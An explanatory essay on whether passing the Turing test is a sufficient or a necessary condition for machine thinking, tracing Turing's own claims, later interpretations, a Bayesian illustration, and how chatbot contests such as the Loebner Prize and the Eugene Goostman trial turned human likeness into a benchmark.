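# The Turing test as a sufficient or a necessary condition for machine thinking, and the debate over human-centred benchmarks of intelligence

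## What is the Turing test, and what do "sufficient" and "necessary" mean?

The Turing test is a proposed way of deciding whether a machine can think. A person exchanges typed messages with two hidden partners, a human and a machine, and then says which is which. If people pick the machine as the human often enough, the machine passes. The British mathematician Alan Turing described the test in 1950 and called it the imitation game. Philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about it ever since, and their debate has become more pressing now that some researchers report that their systems pass.

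Most of the debate is about whether passing the test shows that a machine thinks, and whether failing shows that it does not. Answering one question does not settle the other. Someone can hold that any machine able to converse like a person must be thinking, and also that many thinking machines would converse quite differently from a person. "Thinking", "intelligence" and "consciousness" may refer to different things. The Turing test and the dispute around it concern the first two. Turing granted that consciousness was mysterious, but did not think the mystery had to be solved before answering the question about machines.

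### The rules of the game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing asks "Can machines think?" but rejects defining its terms as a way to answer. If the meaning of "think" lay in how people commonly use the word, an opinion poll could settle the matter, which he considers absurd. He instead replaces the question with a game.

The game is first played by three people, without a machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room, and an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex, sits in another. The interrogator knows the two players only as X and Y, and must question them and then say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. If the man is asked about the length of his hair, for example, he may claim to have a shingled cut with strands nine inches long. Turing thought the woman would probably do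 best to tell the truth, though this gains her little, since the man can also insist that he is the real woman.

The players type because a voice would give them away. Turing's ideal arrangement was a teleprinter, a typewriter wired to another, linking the two rooms. Alternatively, a go-between could repeat the questions and answers. Once a machine joins in, typing also separates what a player can do intellectually from what it can do physically. Turing saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions.

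Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing replaces the original question with whether the interrogator will now decide wrongly as often as in the game between a man and a woman. Taken literally, this seems to require the machine to impersonate a woman, and a few commentators have read it that way. The philosopher Jack Copeland argues that this reading is unlikely in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper. Later in the same paper Turing gives part B to a man, and in 1952 he said that the machine has to pretend to be a man. On Copeland's reading, the man-woman game still matters because the machine is scored against the interrogator's error rate in that game.

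The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes the usual version, in which an interrogator questions a machine and a human, knowing that one of them is a machine but not which. The machine tries to mislead the interrogator, while the human tries to help the interrogator identify it. Recent experiments keep this form. Each interrogator in Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) converses with both players at once through a text-only interface.

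The machine does not have to be honest or accurate. One of Turing's sample questions asks a player to add 34957 to 70764, and after a pause of about thirty seconds the player answers 105621, when the correct sum is 105721. Turing explains later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose, because flawless arithmetic would give it away. *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, an IEEE Spectrum article by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, recounts that in a 1952 BBC radio discussion he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks" and let the judge ask anything.

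### The missing pass mark, and the 70 per cent

Turing did not specify how long a game should last or how often the machine must win. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that he gave no number of games and did not say whether there must be a time limit or interrogators could play until they felt sure. The broadcast *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952) is no more exact. In its version of the test, a jury questions one hidden player at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man, and the machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury.

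Later writers have filled the gap in different ways, but all of them use the pass rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. Some require a pass rate above one half, the rate expected by chance. Others compare the interrogators' errors with their errors in the man-woman game. This comes closest to Turing's wording, but few experimenters have done it because it requires a second set of games with no machine in them. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) ran 37 man-woman games at a New Zealand university for *A Rigorous Turing Test*. The games had no time limit and lasted 24 minutes on average. The interrogators identified the players correctly in 16 of them, or 43 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. In this small sample, then, the two standards set about the same threshold.

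A third way of scoring takes its numbers from the best-known sentence in Turing's paper. He believed that in about fifty years people would be able to programme computers to play so well that, with five minutes to ask questions, an average interrogator would tell the players apart correctly in no more than 70 per cent of games. The machine's pass rate would then be at least 30 per cent. Turing had in mind a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, roughly six thousand times that of the machine then running at Manchester.

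The sentence is a forecast of what computers would manage by about the year 2000, not a standard for how well a machine must play to count as thinking. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the percentage and the time as settings that anyone running the test can adjust, with particular values in the forecast. People have still treated the forecast as the standard. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33 per cent of the judges at a competition, and news spread that it had passed the Turing test.

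Turing's later remarks are evidence against reading the forecast as a pass mark. In the 1952 broadcast he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Unless he had changed his mind in the previous two years, he did not regard 30 per cent after five minutes as success in the full game.

### Sufficient and necessary conditions

"Sufficient" and "necessary" have exact meanings in logic, which Swartz (1997) explains in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*. A condition is sufficient for something if meeting it guarantees that thing. Taking an uneventful scheduled flight from Calgary to Vancouver is sufficient for getting to Vancouver, but not necessary, since one could also drive. A condition is necessary for something if that thing is impossible without it. Having a ticket is necessary for winning a lottery, but not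 sufficient, since most tickets lose.

Passing the Turing test is sufficient for thinking if nothing could pass without thinking, so that a pass shows that the machine thinks. Passing is necessary for thinking if every thinker would pass, so that a failure shows that the machine does not think. The claim that passing is necessary covers every possible thinker, including those that have never met a human being.

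Swartz observes that any condition must be either necessary and sufficient for another, necessary but not sufficient, sufficient but not necessary, or neither. That gives four positions on how passing the Turing test relates to thinking.

Anyone who takes the Turing test as a definition of thinking is committed to its being both a sufficient and a necessary condition. The likeliest example is the philosopher Ned Block, although he stated the view in order to attack it. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, notes that Block, writing in 1981, put the view behind the test in the form of definitions, on which intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. Block's attack used an imagined machine that looks up every reply in a stored table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Block is "perhaps" an example, but probably few people have ever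 explicitly claimed that the test supplies both conditions.

Turing held that passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for thinking, according to Shieber, Copeland and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The main evidence for this reading is his remark that a machine might think in a way very different from a man's and do badly in the game for that reason.

Floridi and Chiriatti take the opposite view in *GPT-3*, a 2020 commentary on the language model of that name: passing the Turing test is necessary but not sufficient for intelligence. They write that not passing "disqualifies an AI from being 'intelligent'", while passing does not qualify it. To show that passing is not sufficient, they point out that a robot mower and a person called Alice may leave identical lawns, yet nobody would infer that the mower is like Alice in any other way. They offer much less support for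 the claim that passing is necessary. They argue that questions requiring a grasp of meaning and context, such as how many feet fit in a shoe, can still expose a machine. But this concerns what machines of the time could do, and being recognisable as a machine is not the same as being unintelligent.

Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, two AI researchers, argue that passing the Turing test is neither sufficient nor necessary for thinking. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (Sugawara and Tsugita, 2023) summarises their 1995 objections. A machine might pass only because the interrogator was not clever enough to ask revealing questions, so a pass proves little. Humans can also fail. At the Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest, judges mistook one person for a machine because the person's paragraphs were long, well written and informative.

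### When the test gives evidence but no guarantee

Few tests of anything guarantee their results, and one can weaken both claims without giving them up. A pass may make thought much more probable without proving it, and a failure may make it less probable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows by how much. Write P(pass | thinks) for the probability that a machine passes, given that it thinks. Then:

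P(thinks | pass) = P(pass | thinks) × P(thinks) ÷ [P(pass | thinks) × P(thinks) + P(pass | does not think) × P(does not think)]

Suppose, as an invented example, that an observer gives a machine an even chance of thinking before the test, so P(thinks) is 0.5. Suppose also that thinking machines pass one time in five, because most of them are not much like people, and that unthinking machines pass one time in a hundred. If the machine passes, the probability that it thinks rises to (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5), or about 0.95. If it fails, the same calculation with the failure rates, 0.8 and 0.99, gives 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.495), or about 0.45. In this example, a pass is much stronger evidence for thinking than a failure is against it.

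The cause of the difference is the ratio between the two groups. Thinkers pass twenty times as often as non-thinkers, so a pass is strong evidence. But thinkers fail nearly as often as non-thinkers do, 80 times in a hundred against 99, so a failure says little about which group the machine belongs to. For a failure to weigh heavily, thinkers would have to pass nearly always. Other invented pass rates, again starting from 0.5, give weaker counterparts of all four positions:

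| Thinkers pass | Non-thinkers pass | P(thinks) after a pass | P(thinks) after a failure | Resembles the view that passing is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | both sufficient and necessary |
| 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.45 | sufficient only |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.02 | necessary only |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | neither |

The probability assigned before the test also matters. A sceptic who starts by giving the machine in the second row a 1 per cent chance of thinking will raise that to about 17 per cent after the same pass. Two people can therefore agree on everything about the test, watch the same game and still disagree about how likely it is that the machine thinks.

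Turing gave no such numbers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the test greatly underspecified for that reason. It says the strength of a pass should depend on the length of the questioning, the skill of the interrogator and of the human player, and the number of separate games. Shieber imagines a machine that types at random and happens to produce good answers, and requiring further passes makes such a fluke as improbable as one likes. Further passes do less to rule out a trick that works on every interrogator, because each pass then has the same cause. Repeated failures can also share a cause. A thinking machine that will not lie about being a machine fails every game, so an observer learns almost nothing more from its tenth failure than from its first.

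Nobody knows the true values for the first two columns of the table. Measuring how often thinking machines pass would require a set of machines already known to think, and whether any machine thinks is the question in dispute. Humans are the only undisputed thinkers who can play the game, and their results are a poor guide to how often other kinds of thinker would pass, because the interrogator's task is to identify the human.

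## What did Turing claim about passing and failing?

In the second section of the 1950 paper, soon after describing the game, Turing considers whether a machine that thinks could fail it. He imagines a man pretending to be a machine. The man would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once, yet nobody would conclude that he could not think. Turing then asks whether a machine might likewise do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a man does. He calls this objection "a very strong one", but replies only that if someone can nevertheless build a machine that plays the game satisfactorily, "we need not be troubled by this objection".

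### What the reply settles and what it leaves open

The objection is that the game is too hard on machines, so some machines that can think would fail it. Turing does not deny this, but replies that the problem does not arise for a machine that passes. His reply depends on the assumption that passing is enough to credit a machine with thought. He does not argue for that assumption here but takes it from the previous page, where he substituted the game for the question of whether machines can think.

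Turing's reply to the objection that machines might think very differently from humans applies only to machines that play the imitation game well. If no machine ever does, the objection stands, and Turing called it a very strong one. A machine that loses may not think, or it may think in a way that does not look human, and the game cannot show which.

Two other passages in the paper support the same reading, though commentators cite them less often. In the third section, Turing admits only digital computers to the game. He writes that this restriction, like his "criterion for 'thinking'", will be unsatisfactory only if digital computers turn out to be unable to play well, which he did not expect. So if every computer played badly, he was prepared to fault the criterion. Someone who thought passing was necessary for thinking would instead conclude that the computers could not think.

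In the other passage, Turing discusses a theological argument that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God gave only to humans, so no animal or machine can think. He replies that he cannot accept any part of it. Later he describes animals' minds as "sub-critical", meaning that an idea put to such a mind produces, on average, less than one idea in return. No animal can type answers to an interrogator, so if passing were necessary for thinking, Turing would have had to accept the argument's conclusion that animals cannot think. This evidence is indirect, because he offered the criterion for machines and never discussed an animal as a player.

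Marginal Revolution's *What does the Turing test really mean?* (2009) proposes reading much of Turing's argument as "Inability to imitate does not rule out intelligence". The post also suggests that Turing may have thought of the test because he had so much difficulty "passing" himself. That is a guess about his motives, and the argument for this reading from Turing's paper does not depend on it.

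### Why a good machine might lose

A machine could lose Turing's game by being too good at something, as the wrong sum in his sample dialogue shows. The player answers 105621 instead of 105721, the mistake a person makes by forgetting to carry the one from the tens column to the hundreds. A machine has to make that sort of mistake, and at a believable speed, or what Turing calls its "deadly accuracy" will give it away.

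Turing adds that a mechanical fault would probably show up as a badly chosen mistake, and the interrogator could then identify the machine by the kind of mistake it made.

In the rest of the dialogue, the player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, saying they could never write poetry, and finds the mating move in a simple chess position after fifteen seconds. Turing assumes that the machine's best strategy is to give the answers a man would naturally give. He considers whether another strategy might work better, but thinks it unlikely to make much difference.

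The interrogator's verdict therefore depends on the weaknesses a player shows as well as its abilities. Suppose two machines are equally good at arithmetic and everything else, but only one hides its skill at arithmetic. That machine may pass while the other fails. Hiding an ability convincingly may itself take thought, since the player has to judge what the interrogator expects of a person. This makes a pass more impressive, but it does not make the other machine any less able. Turing did not regard accuracy as a defect either. Of the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes, he says one is tempted to retort, "Are they any the worse for that?"

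Near the end of the paper, Turing suggests that a machine might not need to fake its errors. Learned processes never give completely certain results, so a machine taught as a child is taught would make mistakes without special coaching. He asks the reader to reconcile this with his earlier remarks about deliberate mistakes. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, gives priority to the later passage. He argues that Turing wanted human fallibility to come from experience, and that a machine engineered specifically to pass does not qualify for the test. He also quotes a lecture from about 1951 in which Turing says that arranging a machine's experiences so that it grows into a form intended in advance would be "a gross form of cheating".

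This would narrow the claim about passing, because only a pass by a machine that had genuinely learned would count. But Turing describes the machine that makes deliberate mistakes as "programmed for playing the game", and in the 1952 broadcast he allowed the machine all sorts of tricks. The remark about cheating, which concerns how to educate a learning machine, shows that he hoped for a machine that learned. It is weaker evidence that he would have rejected a pass by any other kind.

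### A criterion, offered tentatively

Turing calls the game a criterion for thinking and never calls it a definition. A definition has to cover every case, whereas a criterion may settle only the cases that meet it. Copeland lists several writers who say Turing defined thinking, including Ned Block and Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, and replies that nothing in the text supports them.

Turing was also cautious about replacing the old question with the new one. He introduces the new question as "closely related" to the old one, and later says he suggested the replacement "tentatively". He concedes that the original question cannot be dropped altogether, because people will disagree about whether the substitution is appropriate. If the new question simply stated what the old one meant, there would be less to disagree about. He does call the old question "too meaningless to deserve discussion",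 but in the next sentence he predicts that by the end of the century educated people will speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

Turing's new question is whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well in the game, not whether all computers would or whether those available at the time would. He gives this as his reason for not trying the experiment straight away. No number of failures by existing machines could show that the answer is no.

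Two years later, Turing was asked to define thinking in a BBC discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, recorded on 10 January 1952. IEEE Spectrum quotes his answer: "I don't want to give a definition of thinking." If he had to, he said, he could probably add only that it was a sort of buzzing inside his head. He saw no need for the speakers to agree on a definition. He wanted to separate the properties of a brain that were worth discussing from those that were not, such as its having "the consistency of cold porridge". Several listeners complained to the BBC that the speakers had avoided defining thinking.

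Turing then described his test, and was more guarded about passing than he had been in 1950. He said one might call it a test of whether the machine thinks, but that to avoid begging the question it would be better to call the machines that pass "Grade A" machines. He added that asking whether machines could pass was not the same as asking whether they think, though it was near enough for the purpose. These remarks are the best evidence that he distinguished passing from thinking. The case that he regarded passing as sufficient is therefore good but not conclusive. The case that he did not regard it as necessary is stronger, because he himself raised the possibility of a machine that thinks but fails the test, and never withdrew it.

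### A definition in terms of behaviour

Many philosophers have taken Turing for a behaviourist, someone who holds that having a mind is a matter of behaving in certain ways. Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, describes the usual form of this interpretation, in which a certain pattern of behaviour is logically sufficient for intelligence, whatever is going on inside. The best evidence for it is that Turing did not object in the 1952 broadcast when Newman said that, as he understood the test, "you are not allowed to go behind the scenes and criticize the method".

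In the second section of his paper, Turing allows that a machine could think and still fail the game, so he did not define thinking as success in the game. The section is consistent with a weaker behaviourist position, that the right behaviour guarantees thought even though some thinkers behave differently. The remaining dispute is over how strong a guarantee Turing had in mind.

Copeland answers that Turing was recommending the game as a practical test, so he needed the principle that whatever plays it well also thinks to be true only in the actual world. If the principle were a definition, it would have to be true in every possible world, that is, however things might have been, just as it is true in every possible world that bachelors are unmarried. An imaginary machine that passes by looking up stored replies therefore doesn't threaten Turing's claim if nobody could ever build one.

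Copeland finds a hint of this in the same broadcast. Newman observed that a routine for analysing every variation of chess was easy to write but would take thousands of millions of years to run. Turing replied that the time factor was the one question that would involve "all the real technical difficulty". This suggests that he was thinking about what real machines can do in a reasonable time. But it is a single remark, and most of Copeland's case rests on the fact that Turing never made the stronger claim. That fact is also consistent with the philosopher James Moor's interpretation, on which a pass is good inductive evidence of thought.

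### Whether thinking depends on how people respond

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot starts from an earlier report, *Intelligent Machinery*, which Turing wrote in 1948 for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In its last section, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", Turing writes that how far people regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on their "own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. People who can explain and predict its behaviour feel little temptation to imagine intelligence, so two people may disagree about the same object because one of them has worked out its rules. He then describes the earliest version of the imitation game, in which someone plays chess against a human and a chess program. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he thought the player might find it "quite difficult to tell" which was which, and called the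 set-up an idealised form of an experiment he had done.

In *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, Proudfoot (2014) says that whether an emotional concept in this sense applies depends partly on the observer's reactions. Philosophers call such concepts response-dependent, and colour is a standard example. On this view, an object is red only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions, so describing the light it reflects would not fully explain what makes it red. Proudfoot holds that Turing thought of intelligence in the same way. Wheeler quotes her earlier formulation, that a machine is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game played in the actual world. She adds that the machine must fool interrogators at least as often as the man does in the man-woman game.

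This helps explain why the game is scored by counting the interrogator's errors, which is awkward for a behaviourist. It also fits Turing's remark in 1952 that anyone who could see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain would regard the process as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and not as thinking.

On this view, intelligence depends on how average interrogators react under fixed conditions, and Proudfoot stresses that for Turing it also depends on the properties of the object. The view therefore does not make intelligence a matter of opinion, an idea Turing had mocked by mentioning a Gallup poll.

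The 1948 passage doesn't give her claim enough support. Turing writes about when people *regard* something as intelligent, and someone can accept all of this while holding that one of the two observers is mistaken. Phrases such as "temptation to imagine intelligence" fit that reading at least as well as hers. Gonçalves uses the same passage to argue that Turing knew of two opposite biases, with ordinary people readily seeing a mind in a machine and experts who understand its workings explaining the mind away. On this account, the experts' bias is one reason Turing specified average interrogators.

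Another difficulty is that the interrogator in the 1950 game has to say which player is human, not which is intelligent. Being taken for a human in a long, open conversation is a way of appearing intelligent, so Proudfoot can treat a pass as the right kind of response. But an interrogator might find both players highly intelligent and still identify the machine from its faultless arithmetic, so a machine can fail despite appearing intelligent.

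Proudfoot's formulation does not make passing necessary. Theories of response-dependence usually say that a thing has a property *if and only if* it draws a certain response. Wheeler notes that Proudfoot keeps only the "if", without explicitly justifying the omission. He connects it with her view that Turing offered a criterion and with doubts about whether Turing thought passing necessary. The usual form of the theory would conflict with the second section of the 1950 paper, so she has to drop the "only if".

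Wheeler agrees that Turing's concept of intelligence was response-dependent but disagrees about the kind of response-dependence. He distinguishes a "transparency" model, which he attributes to Proudfoot, from a "reference-fixing" model, which he thinks fits Turing better. Roughly, on the transparency model people's responses show what the property is, while on the reference-fixing model they pick out a property whose nature people may discover later. For example, people identified water by its look and taste long before they knew its chemistry, but a different liquid could look and taste the same. If intelligence works like that, a machine could in principle draw the right response without being intelligent, so passing would be good evidence of intelligence but not a guarantee.

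### A thought experiment answering particular critics

The historian and philosopher Bernardo Gonçalves doubts that Turing meant anyone to run the test to decide whether a machine is intelligent. In the doctoral thesis *Machines will think*, Gonçalves (2020) concluded that Turing "cannot have proposed" the game as anything except a thought experiment, an imagined case that serves an argument.

Gonçalves's evidence is partly historical. Turing had been content to test machines on chess until 1949, when Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi pressed him on language. Jefferson had also imagined putting a mechanical turtle beside a real one, and expected the real turtle to expose the other as a fake. Gonçalves sees the man-woman game, in which the second player helps the interrogator, as Turing's answer to that proposal. He appeals to the philosopher Karl Popper's rule that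 the idealisations in an imaginary experiment should be concessions to one's opponent. He also points out that the game and the machines eligible to play it take up little more than three of the paper's 28 pages, while the replies to objections and the programme for learning machines take up more than eighteen.

Turing's interest in imaginable computers and his habit of changing the players from one passage to the next fit this interpretation, but other passages do not. He explains how to carry out the experiment, with a number of interrogators and statistics on how often they are right. He also writes that the only really satisfactory support for his view will come from waiting until the end of the century and "then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves takes this to mean building a learning machine that could do well in such a game. The plainer meaning is that someone should play the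 game and count the results. Turing had already tried something similar with chess in 1948, so "cannot" is too strong.

This experiment would test Turing's forecast, at the start of his sixth section, of how well computers would play the game in about fifty years. It could not show that whatever plays well also thinks, which has to be established by argument.

If Gonçalves is right about the critics, there is a further reason to deny that Turing thought passing was necessary for thinking. Turing would have chosen conversation because his opponents regarded it as the hardest thing to do without thinking, and he could accept their hardest test without believing that every thinker must pass it. This choice would help his case only if his opponents treated a pass as sufficient, and he evidently hoped they would. After arguing that people grant one another thought by "polite convention", he says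 that supporters of the argument from consciousness "will then probably be willing to accept our test".

### How strong the claim about passing was

In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) write that Turing did not establish indistinguishability from a human as "a logically sufficient condition for thought". In their account, he shifted the discussion from an elusive definition to a comparison of performance that people can make, with conversation as evidence.

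A logically sufficient condition for thinking is one that nothing could conceivably meet without thinking, and Turing nowhere says that passing the game is such a condition. Copeland, who defends the test, reaches the same conclusion. It is easy to attribute the claim to Turing by mistake because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people sometimes use the name "Turing test" for a logically sufficient condition. This leaves open whether Turing held that, among machines anyone could really build, those that pass do think.

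Deng and Zhang argue in *The Possibility of Machine Intelligence* that Turing never claimed that passing means a machine is intelligent, and that the test was not originally meant to answer directly whether machines can think. They are right that no sentence in the 1950 paper says passing means intelligence, and Turing's 1952 "Grade A" label supports their reading. But it is then hard to see why he called the game a criterion for thinking, or how a good performance could answer the worry about machines that think differently. The 1950 wording makes most sense if Turing regarded a satisfactory performance as sufficient reason to say that a machine thinks, without trying to prove that exceptions were inconceivable.

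## How did human likeness become a requirement?

Turing accepted that a machine might think and still lose his game, but some later writers have treated human-like conversation as a requirement for machine thinking. Part of that view is much older than computers. The rest developed after 1950, as computer scientists began to call Turing's criterion a definition and the organisers of chatbot competitions turned it into a contest. Few people argued for the requirement, so much of the evidence for how it spread is indirect.

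### Descartes on speech and reason

In the fifth part of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes imagined machines built to look like living things. He thought nobody could tell a well-made mechanical monkey from a real one, but that two failures would distinguish a mechanical human from a real person. It might utter words, but it could never arrange them in new ways to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. It would also fail at some tasks however well it did others, because it would act from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

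Descartes then applied the same tests to animals. He argued that a lack of suitable organs does not explain why they never converse, since magpies and parrots can pronounce words, and people born deaf and mute invent signs to make themselves understood. He added that talking takes very little reason, so animals' failure to do it shows that they have none.

This last step assumes that every creature with reason would use language, which makes language a necessary condition for reason. Descartes's evidence comes from a single species, in which everyone reasons and everyone talks or signs, so it cannot show that a different kind of reasoner would use language. He probably thought language was sufficient as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests he would have granted that only thinking things can reply appropriately to whatever is said to them, and so would have accepted the Turing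 test as a good test of his belief that no machine thinks.

Descartes required the sensible use of words or other signs. A visitor from another planet could meet that condition while being obviously not human. Turing's game added the requirement of being mistaken for a human.

### The demand for language in 1949

Descartes's argument reached Turing through Jefferson, if not earlier. In his June 1949 London lecture, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", Jefferson repeated Descartes's point that a parrot never uses words to express its own thoughts. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, reports that Turing marked this passage in pencil on his copy. Jefferson thought that the "sudden and mysterious leap from the highest animal to man" lay in speech.

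He also said we could not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could "write a sonnet or compose a concerto" out of thoughts and emotions it had felt. That is a necessary condition for equalling a human brain, which is more than thinking. Turing told *The Times* that he did not think one could draw the line even at sonnets, and added that the comparison was perhaps a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine.

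Polanyi raised a different objection at a Manchester seminar on 27 October 1949, where he contrasted the formal rules of a logical system with the informal rules that govern human behaviour. He also dismissed chess as a test of machine intelligence, arguing that a machine can play any game whose rules someone can specify. In 1948, Turing had thought that learning languages would be the most impressive field for a machine, "since it is the most human of these activities", but he chose chess because he judged that language learning depended too much on sense organs and movement. Gonçalves reads Turing's switch to conversation in 1950 as a concession to both critics.

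Human likeness mattered less in Turing's 1948 chess game. Turing specified that the human player should be "rather poor" at chess, which *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) interprets as setting a minimum level of competence for the machine. On that reading, the game could also show whether humans display machine-like intelligence under certain conditions.

The evidence for Jefferson's influence is good, because Turing quotes his conditions in the 1950 paper and answers them. The evidence for Polanyi's influence is weaker. The remark about chess seems to come from a book that Polanyi published in 1958, so we can only guess that he made it to Turing in 1949. Gonçalves is also unsure when Turing read the lecture, and dates it to "probably around Christmas 1949".

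Turing did not adopt his critics' view that a thinker must be like a human, whatever he conceded about the test. In about June 1951 he wrote to the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley that nobody would ever make a man by programming a computer, and that the result would be "just another species of the thinking genus". Gonçalves prints the letter.

### A criterion becomes a definition

In 1956 two American scientists, John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, edited a collection called *Automata Studies*. Their preface refers to "the Turing definition of thinking" and also calls the test a "rather strong criterion". The difference matters because a definition also implies that anything that fails the test does not think. McCarthy and Shannon did not draw that conclusion, and worried only that a machine might pass by looking up its replies in a suitable dictionary, which is a doubt about whether passing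 is sufficient. By using the word "definition", they made passing a necessary condition without arguing for it and perhaps without noticing.

McCarthy and Shannon had also written, with Marvin Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester, the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. They defined the problem, "for the present purpose", as getting a machine to act in ways that "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". This is looser than Turing's game, because nobody has to mistake the machine for a person. A program that multiplied huge numbers instantly would satisfy the Dartmouth description, since people would call a human who did it intelligent, but an interrogator in Turing's game would recognise it as a machine by the same skill.

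The Dartmouth description still takes its examples of intelligence from humans. Its statement of the problem excludes intelligent behaviour that nobody would recognise as intelligent in a person. Later formulations also used humans as the reference point. In *Computers and Thought* (1963), Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman described Turing's test as an unprejudiced comparison of a machine's behaviour with "normal" human thinking behaviour. Minsky wrote in 1968 of making machines do things that would "require intelligence if done by men".

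Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, defined an intelligent act as one that accomplishes something people would call intelligent in a human being. The essayist Mark Halpern objects in *The Trouble with the Turing Test* (The New Atlantis, 2006) that any tool with a moderately complex function would then be intelligent. If he is right, such definitions are too broad to be the source of a strict requirement of human likeness. They made human behaviour the standard for judging machines, but left open whether a machine that falls short of it could still be intelligent.

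The popular version of the test also treated passing as enough to show that a machine thinks. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), Turing has settled whether the computer HAL can think, because a machine that nobody can tell from a man in a prolonged conversation is thinking, "by any sensible definition of the word".

### ELIZA, the Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

In 1966 the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations without understanding them. ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords, split the sentence around the most important one and fitted the pieces into a ready-made reply. If someone typed that ELIZA seemed to hate them, it could swap the pronouns and ask what made them think so. When it found no keyword, it used a stock remark or returned to an earlier topic. In its best-known script, ELIZA played a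 psychotherapist who reflects patients' statements back to them, a role that required almost no knowledge of the world.

Some users were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and Weizenbaum called this a "striking form of Turing's test". Unlike Turing's game, it had no human player for comparison, and the users were not trying to expose a machine. Gonçalves argues that Weizenbaum, who had published "How to Make a Computer *Appear* Intelligent" in 1962, changed the question from whether a machine could learn to imitate human intelligence to how little it takes to mislead people. The tendency to credit a program with understanding on such slight grounds became known as the ELIZA effect. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* (2025), sees the same tendency behind the successes of later chatbots.

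In 1991 the entrepreneur Hugh Loebner set up a yearly chatbot competition in Turing's name. Joseph Weintraub's program PC Therapist won the first three contests and fooled half the judges in 1991. The organisers had made the task easier by restricting each conversation to one topic. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter reject such restrictions as a way to make the test usable in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, unsubtle questions easily exposed the programs entered in the 1990s, and people widely agreed that their makers were aiming only at the minor prize for the year's best entry.

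Gonçalves calls Weizenbaum's influence on the Loebner Prize "unmistakable". The winning programs certainly resembled Weizenbaum's ELIZA, but that does not show where Loebner got the idea, and the prize began 25 years after ELIZA. A competition that pays for human likeness would have attracted such programs even without Weizenbaum's influence.

The Eugene Goostman event showed how far the contest had replaced the criterion. The University of Reading held it at the Royal Society in London on 7 June 2014. Conversations lasted five minutes, and the pass mark, fooling more than 30 per cent of the judges, came from Turing's forecast. Ten of the 30 judges took the program for a human. Nine would have been exactly 30 per cent, which was not enough to pass. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 51 per cent. The program also posed as a boy writing in a second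 language, which gave judges a reason to excuse its mistakes and ignorance.

PC Therapist had fooled a larger share of its judges 23 years earlier, though on an easier task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites the chatbot Cleverbot, which did even better in 2011, and considers all three trials too small to support a general conclusion.

Turing allowed that a machine that failed his test might still be thinking in an unfamiliar way. A contest scored on human likeness just ranks that machine lower, and nobody has a reason to ask why it failed. This may have encouraged people to treat human likeness as a requirement, but the evidence is mostly complaints from experts. In 1995 Minsky urged Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize", and Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford attacked the test itself as a goal for AI. These complaints show that some researchers thought the test had become harmful,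 but not what the public believed.

### The AI effect

People often assume that a task requires intelligence until a machine succeeds at it, and then decide that it never did. This is the AI effect, which Gonçalves describes as the counterpart of the ELIZA effect. Martha Pollack, an AI researcher at the University of Michigan, complained that as soon as her field solves a problem, "we come to view it as just another computer system".

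Chess is the usual example. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, McCarthy said he was disappointed that the achievement owed more to computing power than to thinking. He explained that programmers had progressed by using brute-force search instead of rules, based on human expertise, for discarding unpromising moves. This search needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player does.

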